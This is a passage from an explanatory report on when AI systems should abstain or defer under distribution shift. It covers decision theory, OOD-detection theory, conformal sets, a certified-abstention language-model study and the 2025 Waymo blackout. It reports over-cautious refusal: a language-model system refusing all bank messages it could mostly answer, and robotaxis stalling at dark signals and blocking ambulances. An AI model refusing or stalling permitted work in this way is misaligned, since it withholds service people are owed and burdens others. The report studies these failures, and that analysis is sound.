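These rules are easy to apply when the choice is between answering and abstaining at a fixed penalty. The worst-case rule compares the lower end of the interval with Chow's threshold. If the threshold lies inside the interval, minimax regret compares it with the midpoint, here 0.775, while maximality leaves the choice open and someone has to make it.

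If the interval is 0 to 1, the worst-case rule abstains whenever a mistake is worse than an abstention, as it would if the estimator had returned zero. Minimax regret abstains when a mistake is more than twice as bad as an abstention. The clinic can therefore be as cautious as it would be with a default of zero without recording a forecast of failure, and the night staff can apply a different rule to the same interval. If the estimator must report a single number, 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case squared error, not zero.

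#### A car that has never seen a crash

Löhr and colleagues show what an interval can add to a cautious decision rule by simulating a car that plans a route from past records. The short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash on about 27 percent of drives, but its average reward is higher than that of the long, safe route. They varied how many observations of each hazardous square the records contained.

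An agent that maximised its average reward always took the short route. A risk-averse agent with point estimates avoided the short route once there were enough observations, but as long as the records contained no crash, it estimated the crash risk as zero and drove into the hazard. If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10 percent of the time, so five observations of a square will include no crash 59 percent of the time.

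The third agent never crashed. It used intervals that contained every crash probability reasonably compatible with the records. For example, suppose a probability counts as compatible if it makes the records at least 5 percent as likely as the best-fitting one does. With no observations, the crash probability could then be as high as 100 percent, which is the minimum-competence default. It could be as high as 45 percent after five observations without a crash, and 6 percent after 50.

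The third agent also gave up some average reward, since the short route was better on average despite the crashes. Judged by expected cost, the reckless agent had the better policy. Anyone who prefers the third agent is rejecting that standard for crashes, which is reasonable but should be a deliberate choice.

Löhr and colleagues count how many training images have features similar to those of a new image, and widen the interval when there are few. They tested this on tissue images with increasingly severe corruptions. On the worst 1, 5 and 20 percent of predictions, their method's average loss was no higher than that of the other methods. Averaged over all predictions, its loss was slightly higher than theirs under mild corruption and lower under severe corruption. However, an unfamiliar image would still get a narrow interval if its features were similar to those of many training images.

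### When the fallback also makes mistakes

So far an abstention has had a fixed cost, as if the radiologist were always right or always equally wrong. If the radiologist is right with probability h and a consultation costs F, an abstention costs F + (1 − h) × W. Putting this into Chow's rule gives a new condition for answering:

p > h − F / W

The system should answer if it is more likely to be right than the radiologist, with a small allowance for the price of asking. In one experiment, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets that price at 5 percent of the cost of a mistake. With mistakes at 10, a consultation then costs 0.5, and the totals for the clinic's 1,000 images are:

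| Radiologist's accuracy | Cost of an abstention | Threshold | Answer all | Abstain on all | Answer the best 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 90% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 85% | 2 | 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 75% | 3 | 70% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 |

The original cost of 1 therefore corresponds to a radiologist who is right 95 percent of the time. At 85 percent, abstaining on everything is no better than answering everything. With a default of zero, the system would still hand over every unfamiliar image, because zero is below the threshold unless the radiologist is right less than 5 percent of the time.

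The comparison should use the radiologist's accuracy on the images that the system hands over. These may be the hardest ones, and the radiologist may be unfamiliar with the new scanner too. The classifier is right on 64 percent of the 500 low-scoring images, so letting it answer costs an average of 3.6 per image. If these images are so noisy that the radiologist is right on only 60 percent of them, handing one over costs an average of 4.5, and the clinic would do better to let the classifier answer.

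An expert's accuracy can also change during a work shift. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most work on deferral assumes human reliability is fixed, although people get tired and have biases. Their system uses an expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions to decide whether to hand over a case. It made better use of the expert than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

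Systems that learn when to defer also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested several on photographs of the retina. Adding noise or blur made the systems' behaviour more sensitive to the penalty set for deferring. For one method, lowering the penalty sometimes led to fewer deferrals, the opposite of what Chow's rule would produce. A clinic that lowers the penalty to get more caution on a new scanner should check that deferrals actually increase.

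## Can safety on unseen inputs be guaranteed without refusing almost everything?

The clinic would like the classifier to answer at least some of the new scanner's images, with a guarantee that few of the answers are wrong. The old scanner's data can't provide that guarantee on their own. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a white patch at the base of the lung:

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
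|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | the patch means pneumonia | the patch means pneumonia |
| Hypothesis B | the patch means pneumonia | the machine produces the patch, and the lung is normal |

Both hypotheses fit every training image, so a method that learns only from those images gives the same output whichever one is true. Since "pneumonia" is wrong under B and "normal" is wrong under A, only abstaining avoids a mistake under both. Unless some assumption rules out one of the hypotheses, a similar pair exists for every unseen image, and a system that must never be wrong has to abstain on all such images.

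High accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee safety on new inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that new inputs may cluster around a single mistake. A classifier that is right on 99.9 percent of the old images could be wrong on every new one if the new images all resemble the 0.1 percent it gets wrong.

### When can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

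A more modest goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably and refuse only those. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when an algorithm that sees only familiar data can learn to do this nearly as well as the best possible detector, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that might occur. The paper proves that this is impossible if the two kinds of data may overlap, and in many cases even if they may not. For detectors built from fully connected networks, it is possible with non-overlapping data only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The paper concludes that we should not expect any detector to work everywhere.

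Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also count detection as learnable if the algorithm always finishes eventually, even if the number of training examples it needs can't be known beforehand. Under this weaker definition, detection is learnable if a gap of known size separates the familiar data from the unfamiliar data, but not always if the two merely don't overlap.

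For example, suppose that a single number from 0 to 10, such as contrast, describes each X-ray, and that every unfamiliar image differs from every familiar one by more than 1. If the detector accepts only images within 1 of a training image, it never accepts an unfamiliar one, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. The range splits into ten parts of width 1, and the detector can reject a familiar image only if no training image falls in the same part. With 1,000 training images, it rejects at most 0.4 percent of familiar images on average.

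Without the gap, an image with a contrast of 5.01 could be unfamiliar even if the training set contains familiar images at 5.00 and 5.02, and more training images would not rule this out. The gap is also less useful when it takes more numbers to describe each image. With 20 numbers, there are at least 10²⁰ parts to fill. The networks that provably report low confidence far from their training data have a similar limitation because their guarantee also depends on distance.

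Even a perfect detector could guarantee safety on the new scanner's images only by refusing all of them. To answer some of them safely, the clinic needs an assumption about the labels as well as the inputs.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) assumes that the learner has a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each input, the learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know" and then see the right answer. An adversary may choose the inputs, however unusual. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a limit fixed in advance.

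In one of their examples, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, causes a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. If the patrons are Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan, there are 12 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The algorithm keeps all the pairs that fit what has happened so far and answers only if they all make the same prediction. An evening might go like this:

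1. Ann and Bob are in the bar. The 12 hypotheses disagree, so the algorithm says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, so the instigator is Ann or Bob and the peacemaker is Cara or Dan. Four hypotheses remain.
2. Cara and Dan are in the bar. All four hypotheses predict no fight, so the algorithm does too, although it has never seen either of them there.
3. Ann and Cara are in the bar. The hypotheses disagree again. A fight breaks out, so Ann is the instigator and Dan the peacemaker. The algorithm can now answer for every group.

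Each "I don't know" rules out at least one hypothesis, so with 12 hypotheses the algorithm can output it at most 11 times. With 20 patrons there are 380 hypotheses and more than a million possible groups, but the algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 379 times.

The correct output for a new input can therefore be certain, including when the output is a measurement. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of three inputs, and (1, 1, 1) gave 3 and (1, 0, 0) gave 1. Then (0, 1, 1) must give 2 and (100, 0, 0) must give 100. Rejecting inputs by a distance-based novelty score would needlessly exclude (100, 0, 0) because it is far from the data.

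Li, Littman and Walsh also cover the case in which the learner has to estimate a probability from yes-or-no outcomes. If the classifier has the same unknown competence on every image from the new scanner, an estimator can say "I don't know" for

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled images and then report a competence that is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent probability, that is 738 images.

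The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis being on the list. Forbidding all mistakes can also make the number of abstentions very large. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) gives the example of a rule that is positive for exactly one input. With 1,024 possible inputs, a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "negative" until it is wrong, and then it knows the rule.

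They proved that a few mistakes reduce the number of abstentions sharply for any finite list of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know" answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

The algorithm follows the majority when only a few hypotheses disagree with it. If the majority turns out to be wrong, only those few hypotheses remain. An estimator that needs only near-certainty can therefore refuse far fewer inputs than one that needs certainty, but this doesn't help if a single mistake would be catastrophic.

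### Using unlabelled images from the new domain

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the learner has labelled examples from the old domain and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new one. The new inputs can be anything, but the rule that maps inputs to labels must stay the same and belong to a known class.

Suppose a blood value is normal within some unknown range. In the training data, 4.2 and 5.8 are normal, while 3.0 and 7.5 are abnormal. A new value of 5 must be normal, and a value of 20 must be abnormal even though it is far outside the training data. The system has to abstain only between 3.0 and 4.2 and between 5.8 and 7.5.

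If all the training examples are abnormal, the normal range could lie in any gap between them, so the system must use the unlabelled values to decide when to abstain. If 300 of 1,000 new patients fall into one gap, calling them all abnormal could mean 300 mistakes, so the system abstains on them. If only two fall into a gap, it can call them abnormal and risk two mistakes.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to other classes of rules:

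1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree, then repeat step 2 with the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when no such classifier is left.

This algorithm builds on the problem of hypotheses A and B. The true rule agrees with all the training labels, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If the classifier were still wrong on many of the inputs it answers, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

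The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all new inputs and abstentions as a share of old ones. With 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the limits for ranges like the one in the blood test are 26 percent for wrong answers and 13 percent for abstentions, and they hold with 95 percent probability. With a million of each kind of example, the limits fall to 3.1 and 1.5 percent. Neural networks can express a much richer set of rules, so they would need far more data.

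Counting wrong answers as a share of all inputs can also make a system look better than selective risk does, which is the share of its answers that are wrong. If the system answers only 10 percent of the new scanner's images, and 3 percent of all the images receive a wrong answer, then 30 percent of its answers are wrong.

The abstention rate on new inputs is at most the rate on old inputs plus the distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If no image from the new scanner could have come from the old one, this upper bound is 100 percent, so the system could refuse every input without violating the guarantee. It may still answer many inputs, as it does for a blood value of 20, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

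Goldwasser and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on handwriting. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters and gave it a mixture of lower and upper case. It rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it accepted. In another test, an adversary found letters that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. A confidence threshold is applied to each copy separately, so if one copy passes, they all do. This algorithm can detect the cluster of copies.

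Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such guarantees are impossible without the unlabelled batch, according to the follow-up paper *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021). A clinic that needs an answer for the first patient on the new scanner doesn't have a batch yet, though it could run the algorithm at the end of each day and recheck the flagged images.

### Asking for help near the edge of experience

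Some systems have to act on each input as it arrives, and a wrong action may be irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe is the product of each action's probability of avoiding it. The goal is to make that chance nearly as good as the mentor's while the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks towards zero.

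The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as advice for the current one. They assume that using it lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose that situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and that knowing the safe action in one section does not help predict it in any other. With L = 1, a wrong action adds only about 0.0025 percent to the risk of catastrophe on average. But an agent that makes a million decisions and asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. These risks add up, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 0.01 percent, while the mentor's is 100 percent. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in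 the worst case, any agent that asks questions on a share of decisions that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour also follows a rule from a class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an algorithm that handles each situation as follows:

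1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks through the situations in which unfamiliarity made it ask for help and the mentor chose this same action. It finds the one closest to the current situation.
3. If the distance is above a threshold, or there is no such situation, the agent asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores it.
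4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Suppose the clinic uses this algorithm to decide whether patients with a lung nodule can go home or need more tests. The decision depends only on width, with a threshold of 0.5 millimetres.

| Nodule | Proposed action | Closest stored case with that action | What the system does |
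|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mm | go home | none | asks; the radiologist says "go home" |
| 3.3 mm | go home | 3.0 mm | sends the patient home |
| 9.0 mm | go home | 3.0 mm | asks; the radiologist says "more tests" |
| 8.8 mm | more tests | 9.0 mm | orders more tests |

If L is 0.01 per millimetre, the second decision is at most 0.3 percentage points less safe than the radiologist's own. The guarantee requires both a limit on the harm from each mistake, which the distance provides, and a limit on the number of mistakes, which the learning algorithm provides.

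If n numbers describe each situation and the agent makes T decisions, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This grows more slowly than T, so the share of decisions that need a question shrinks towards zero. The upper bound on the added risk of catastrophe over the whole run also approaches zero as T grows, because the agent uses a smaller distance threshold for longer runs. The table shows the share of questions calculated from the formula without its constants, so only the pattern matters.

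| Numbers describing a situation | Share of questions in 10,000 decisions | In 100 million decisions | Decisions until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 40% | 16% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 66% | 43% | 10²² |

When each situation is described by ten numbers, the guarantee that the agent will become self-sufficient means little in practice. These are worst-case limits, and an agent whose situations are mostly alike would ask for help much less often. The 2025 paper also proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though the agent can never start over after a mistake.

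The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs a measure of distance that reflects real similarity. If that measure puts a harmless shadow and a tumour close together, advice about one may be dangerous when applied to the other. The theorem also assumes that the mentor always answers, and its guarantee is only relative to the mentor, who may also be wrong.

### Prediction sets that grow to include everything

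Conformal prediction, which supplied the intervals in the engineering tests, can also produce a set of labels instead of a single one. For the clinic, it would work like this:

1. Take labelled images that the classifier did not train on, and give each one a score for how badly its true label fits, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave that label.
2. Find the cutoff that about 95 percent of these scores stay below.
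3. For a new image, include every label whose score is below the cutoff.

The set then contains the true label with at least 95 percent probability, however bad the classifier is. The proof requires the labelled images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition fails if the new image comes from a new scanner.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each disease is can also make prediction sets less likely to contain the true label. Suppose 80 percent of patients are healthy and their sets contain the true label 99 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent have pneumonia and their sets contain it only 79 percent of the time. The average is 95 percent, but it falls to 89 percent if half the patients have pneumonia during an epidemic. The paper recommends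 recalibrating with new labelled data from each domain.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for covariate shift, where only the inputs change. It weights each labelled image by how common such images are in the new domain divided by how common they are in the old one. The new image gets a weight too, but its true label is unknown, so the method takes the precaution of treating its score as infinite. This is why the sets can grow without limit.

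If 999 labelled images each have a weight of 1, a new image with a weight of 1 has 0.1 percent of the total weight, which hardly affects the cutoff. A new image with a weight of 100 has 9 percent. The finite scores then account for only 91 percent of the total, so the 95 percent cutoff is infinite and the set includes every label. In this example, that happens for any new image with a weight above about 53.

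A set with all three of the clinic's labels amounts to an abstention. It contains the right answer for any patient with one of the three conditions, but not for the patient with a tumour. This mechanism also explains why the weighted method that Lawal and colleagues tested abstained so often on the power plant data.

The guarantee also assumes that the weights are known, but developers usually have to estimate them, for instance with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Errors in the weights can make the sets too small. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) addresses this problem for changes in how common each label is. Its method uses the largest cutoff that any plausible weights would require, which preserves the guarantee but makes the sets larger.

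*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if inputs and labels can change together in any way, no method can find the right cutoff for each class without labels from the new domain.

### Certified abstention in a language-model system

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful a certificate is for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. The model gives each option a probability, and a separate risk score predicts whether the model's choice is wrong. The system abstains if the score is above a threshold.

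The certificate states that the threshold's selective risk is below a target, such as 10 percent, and the procedure behind it is right at least 90 percent of the time. To produce the certificate, Saeed and colleagues used 800 labelled examples from four familiar tasks, including news topics and school science questions. They fitted the risk score and proposed thresholds using half of these examples, plus examples from two other tasks that stood in for a shift. On the other half, they tested the thresholds from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passed if a statistical upper limit on its error rate was below the target. They stopped at the first failure and used the last threshold that had passed.

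For inputs that seemed unfamiliar, the system used the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on the familiar tasks and the other on the stand-in tasks. Saeed and colleagues say no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they could only measure how often the system missed its target on them. They tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on nine shifted sets of questions, with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model.

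| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on familiar tasks, 10% target | 51% | 93% |
| Coverage on shifted tasks, 10% target | 33% | 60% |
| Average selective risk on shifted tasks | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Tests that missed the 10% target | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Coverage on shifted tasks, 5% target | 0% | 1.4% |

At the 10 percent target, the system kept a useful share of its coverage and usually met the target, though this was not guaranteed. At 5 percent, it almost never answered, and in five of the six runs it also abstained on every familiar input. The main reason is the small number of labelled examples. A threshold needs at least 45 answered examples to pass at the 5 percent target even with no mistakes, and with 60, a single mistake makes it fail.

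The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. In a test with one training run per model, one task was to sort messages from a bank's customers into 77 categories, and the system refused every message. The larger model was right on about 56 percent of these messages, so more than half of its refusals were over-cautious. On MMLU, both models made confident mistakes. Even after an alarm detected the shift and the system switched to its stricter threshold, the larger model answered 59 percent of the questions and got 12.5 percent of them wrong.

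Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some questions, so that every remaining answer was wrong, as with the X-ray of a tumour. The system abstained on only about 40 percent of these questions. It received no warning because the question text was familiar and only the options had changed.

Labels from the new domain can restore a certificate, though not reliably. Saeed and colleagues trained two models further on several new tasks, then certified a separate threshold for each task on 160 labelled examples. On a set of customer requests, half of which fit none of the specific options, the share of inputs answered rose from zero to 45 percent for the smaller model and 67 percent for the larger one, with error rates of 4.5 and 3.5 percent. On financial news, the smaller model answered only 1 percent of the inputs and got 40 percent of those wrong, while the larger one answered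 7 percent and got 27 percent of those wrong.

### What fails without any labels

Suppose the clinic has plenty of images from the new scanner but nobody to label any of them. The guarantees then fare as follows:

| Method | Limit on mistakes | Limit on abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with a known gap | holds, because the system answers no unfamiliar input | none |
| "Knows what it knows" | holds if the true hypothesis is on the list | fails, because an "I don't know" no longer rules anything out |
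| Rejectron | holds if the true rule is in the class and has not changed | none if the domains don't overlap |
| Asking for help | fails, unless the agent can safely stop | fails |
| Weighted conformal sets | holds if the weights are right and only the inputs have changed | none, since a set may include every label |
| Certified threshold | fails | fails |

The guarantees that limit mistakes while still letting the system answer some of the new images all assume that images and diagnoses are related in the same way on both scanners. Unlabelled images cannot confirm this. The relation can change while the inputs still look familiar, as it did in the carbon monoxide data. If the white patch indicates pneumonia on one scanner and nothing on the other, Rejectron and the weighted sets could both give the wrong diagnosis while their guarantees still appeared to hold. The clinic would find out only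 by establishing the true diagnosis for some of these patients.

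## What does over-cautious refusal cost in safety-critical systems?

Most of the examples so far assume that someone is free to deal with each abstention, but they may be busy, far away, or affected by the same event that made the system abstain. All three problems occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when driverless taxis stopped in the road during a power cut and waited for advice from staff who could not keep up.

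### The San Francisco blackout

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer requests, and the car can use or reject their advice. Asking an agent is therefore a form of abstention, with the agent as the fallback.

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for a reply.

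The most detailed figures come from a filing that Waymo (2026) made to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve it.

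These figures don't measure how many of the stops were over-cautious refusals. Ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour caused some of them. When a car drove on after a reply, nobody knows whether it needed the reply. The 7,000 crossings suggest the cars were good at handling dark signals, although some of those crossings followed a confirmation.

#### Delays to emergency services

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the transport, fire, police and emergency departments. Fire department records list three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way:

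- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it before other units could get in.
- A stationary Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m., a Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to another fire. The city had already sent two messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

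Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The city identified 42 incidents with robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount, because its staff were busy with the emergency, but says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

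At a city hearing in March 2026, the head of the emergency department said that first responders had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo's confirmation rule didn't account for this burden. The rule balanced a mistake at an intersection against a short wait for the passenger, but the person in the delayed ambulance had to wait too.

#### What Waymo changed

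Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. By December its fleet had become too large for them. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there have an explanation for the dark signals and send fewer requests.

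At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo described the situation as a novel challenge, but the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre pointed out in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California loses power all the time.

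### How a fallback gets overloaded

A company can easily plan its staffing if requests are independent. Suppose a large fleet sends an average of 50 requests a minute. The number in any one minute typically differs from that average by about 7, the square root of 50. Staff who can clear 100 requests a minute will almost never fall behind, and half of them may seem unnecessary.

But unfamiliar situations often reach many cars at once. Suppose a blackout raises the number of requests to 150 a minute. The staff still clear 100, so the backlog grows by 50 every minute:

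| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1,500 | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 3,000 | 30 minutes |

If the surge ends after half an hour and requests fall back to 50 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the backlog. A delay like this may be one reason the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

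A real backlog would grow more slowly towards the end, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests, but this only helps once much of the fleet has stopped. Stopped cars also cause congestion, which can create more situations in which other cars request help.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. The company hasn't published how many agents were on duty during the blackout or how long they take to handle a request. Some of its own facilities also lost power at about 3 p.m.

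In the example, the company could prevent the backlog by hiring 50% more staff, but the extra staff would have little to do on most days. It could also have the cars send a third fewer requests, reducing them to 100 a minute. A fairly small change in the threshold for asking can therefore determine whether a queue forms. Each car already waiting makes the next abstention more harmful, so under Chow's rule the confidence threshold below which a car asks for help should fall during a surge. A novelty score would instead lead cars to ask more often, because every car is in an unusual situation.

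Marking a region as blacked out works well because the cars were all sending nearly the same question, so one person who knows about the power cut can answer for hundreds of them. But if that answer is wrong, they all make the same mistake. During the blackout, for example, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong.

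The clinic's radiologists would face a similar surge on the new scanner's first day if the estimator gave all its images the minimum score.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Engineers call the state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip a minimal risk condition. A January 2026 draft of the state's testing rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. (The DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars.)

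This definition is about crashes, so a car that stands still at an intersection may satisfy it while blocking an ambulance, because the car is unlikely to hit anything. Crash risk also depends on where the car stops. Stopping in a parking bay is safe, but stopping in a freeway lane, on a railway crossing or in rising water may be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted rules for commercial service, addresses part of this problem. It requires manufacturers to describe how a car will come to a safe stop after a failure, including how it will move away from active traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". In gridlock, the car may not be able to leave those lanes at all.

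Pulling over also requires competence. The car has to find a free space, change lanes and detect cyclists in the same conditions that lowered its estimated competence at driving. An estimator that reports zero competence for everything the car could do leaves no basis for choosing between stopping where it is and driving 50 metres to the kerb. Estimating competence separately for each manoeuvre would be more useful, much as the simulated lunar vehicle did better when it scored regions of the image instead of the whole scene.

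### Robotaxis that should have stopped

In other cases the cars were not cautious enough. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at a lower speed. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, which for robotaxis usually means a software update.

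A better novelty score might not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the danger. The mistake was in the rule that turned the warning into an action. Slowing down is a sensible compromise when a car may need more time to react, but it doesn't make deep water passable.

Other companies' cars have had similar problems. On June 20, a car from Amazon's Zoox drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, and Zoox then recalled its whole fleet (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). On July 4, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove through lit fireworks, and one, which was empty, caught fire (Maxwell, 2026, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*).

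Trying to prevent excessive caution can cause dangerous behaviour. In 2025, Waymo cars in Georgia and Texas stopped for school buses but then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had programmed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A car that was correctly waiting could therefore register as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars, but violations continued after the update, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026.

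#### The freeway restriction

Freeway construction zones caused the most serious consequences for Waymo. After several of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in April and May 2026, the company paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo made corrections and resumed the rides, but on November 5 three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco.

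The next day, another Waymo tried to get past a rolling roadblock. Police cars with flashing lights were weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, which they usually do so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first rolling roadblock as a driver confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He could see that overtaking was a bad idea without knowing the rule. A competence estimator could likewise be useful without recognising the manoeuvre, if it gave a low score to overtaking in a situation the car did not understand.

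On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called their operation there an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company also suspended freeway rides in other states, and says the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

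On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

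With a ban like this, a regulator imposes a minimum-competence default on a whole type of road. Like other blanket refusals, the ban also stops trips that would have gone well. Waymo told the city hearing that its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers do. If the advantage were similar on freeways, sending those passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the figure is the company's own and covers San Francisco as a whole, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a car enters a construction zone at speed.

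The blackout and the freeway cases do not call for making every car more cautious or less cautious, because stopping more readily would have added to the problems during the blackout, while more decisive cars would have handled the floods even worse.

### What regulators ask for

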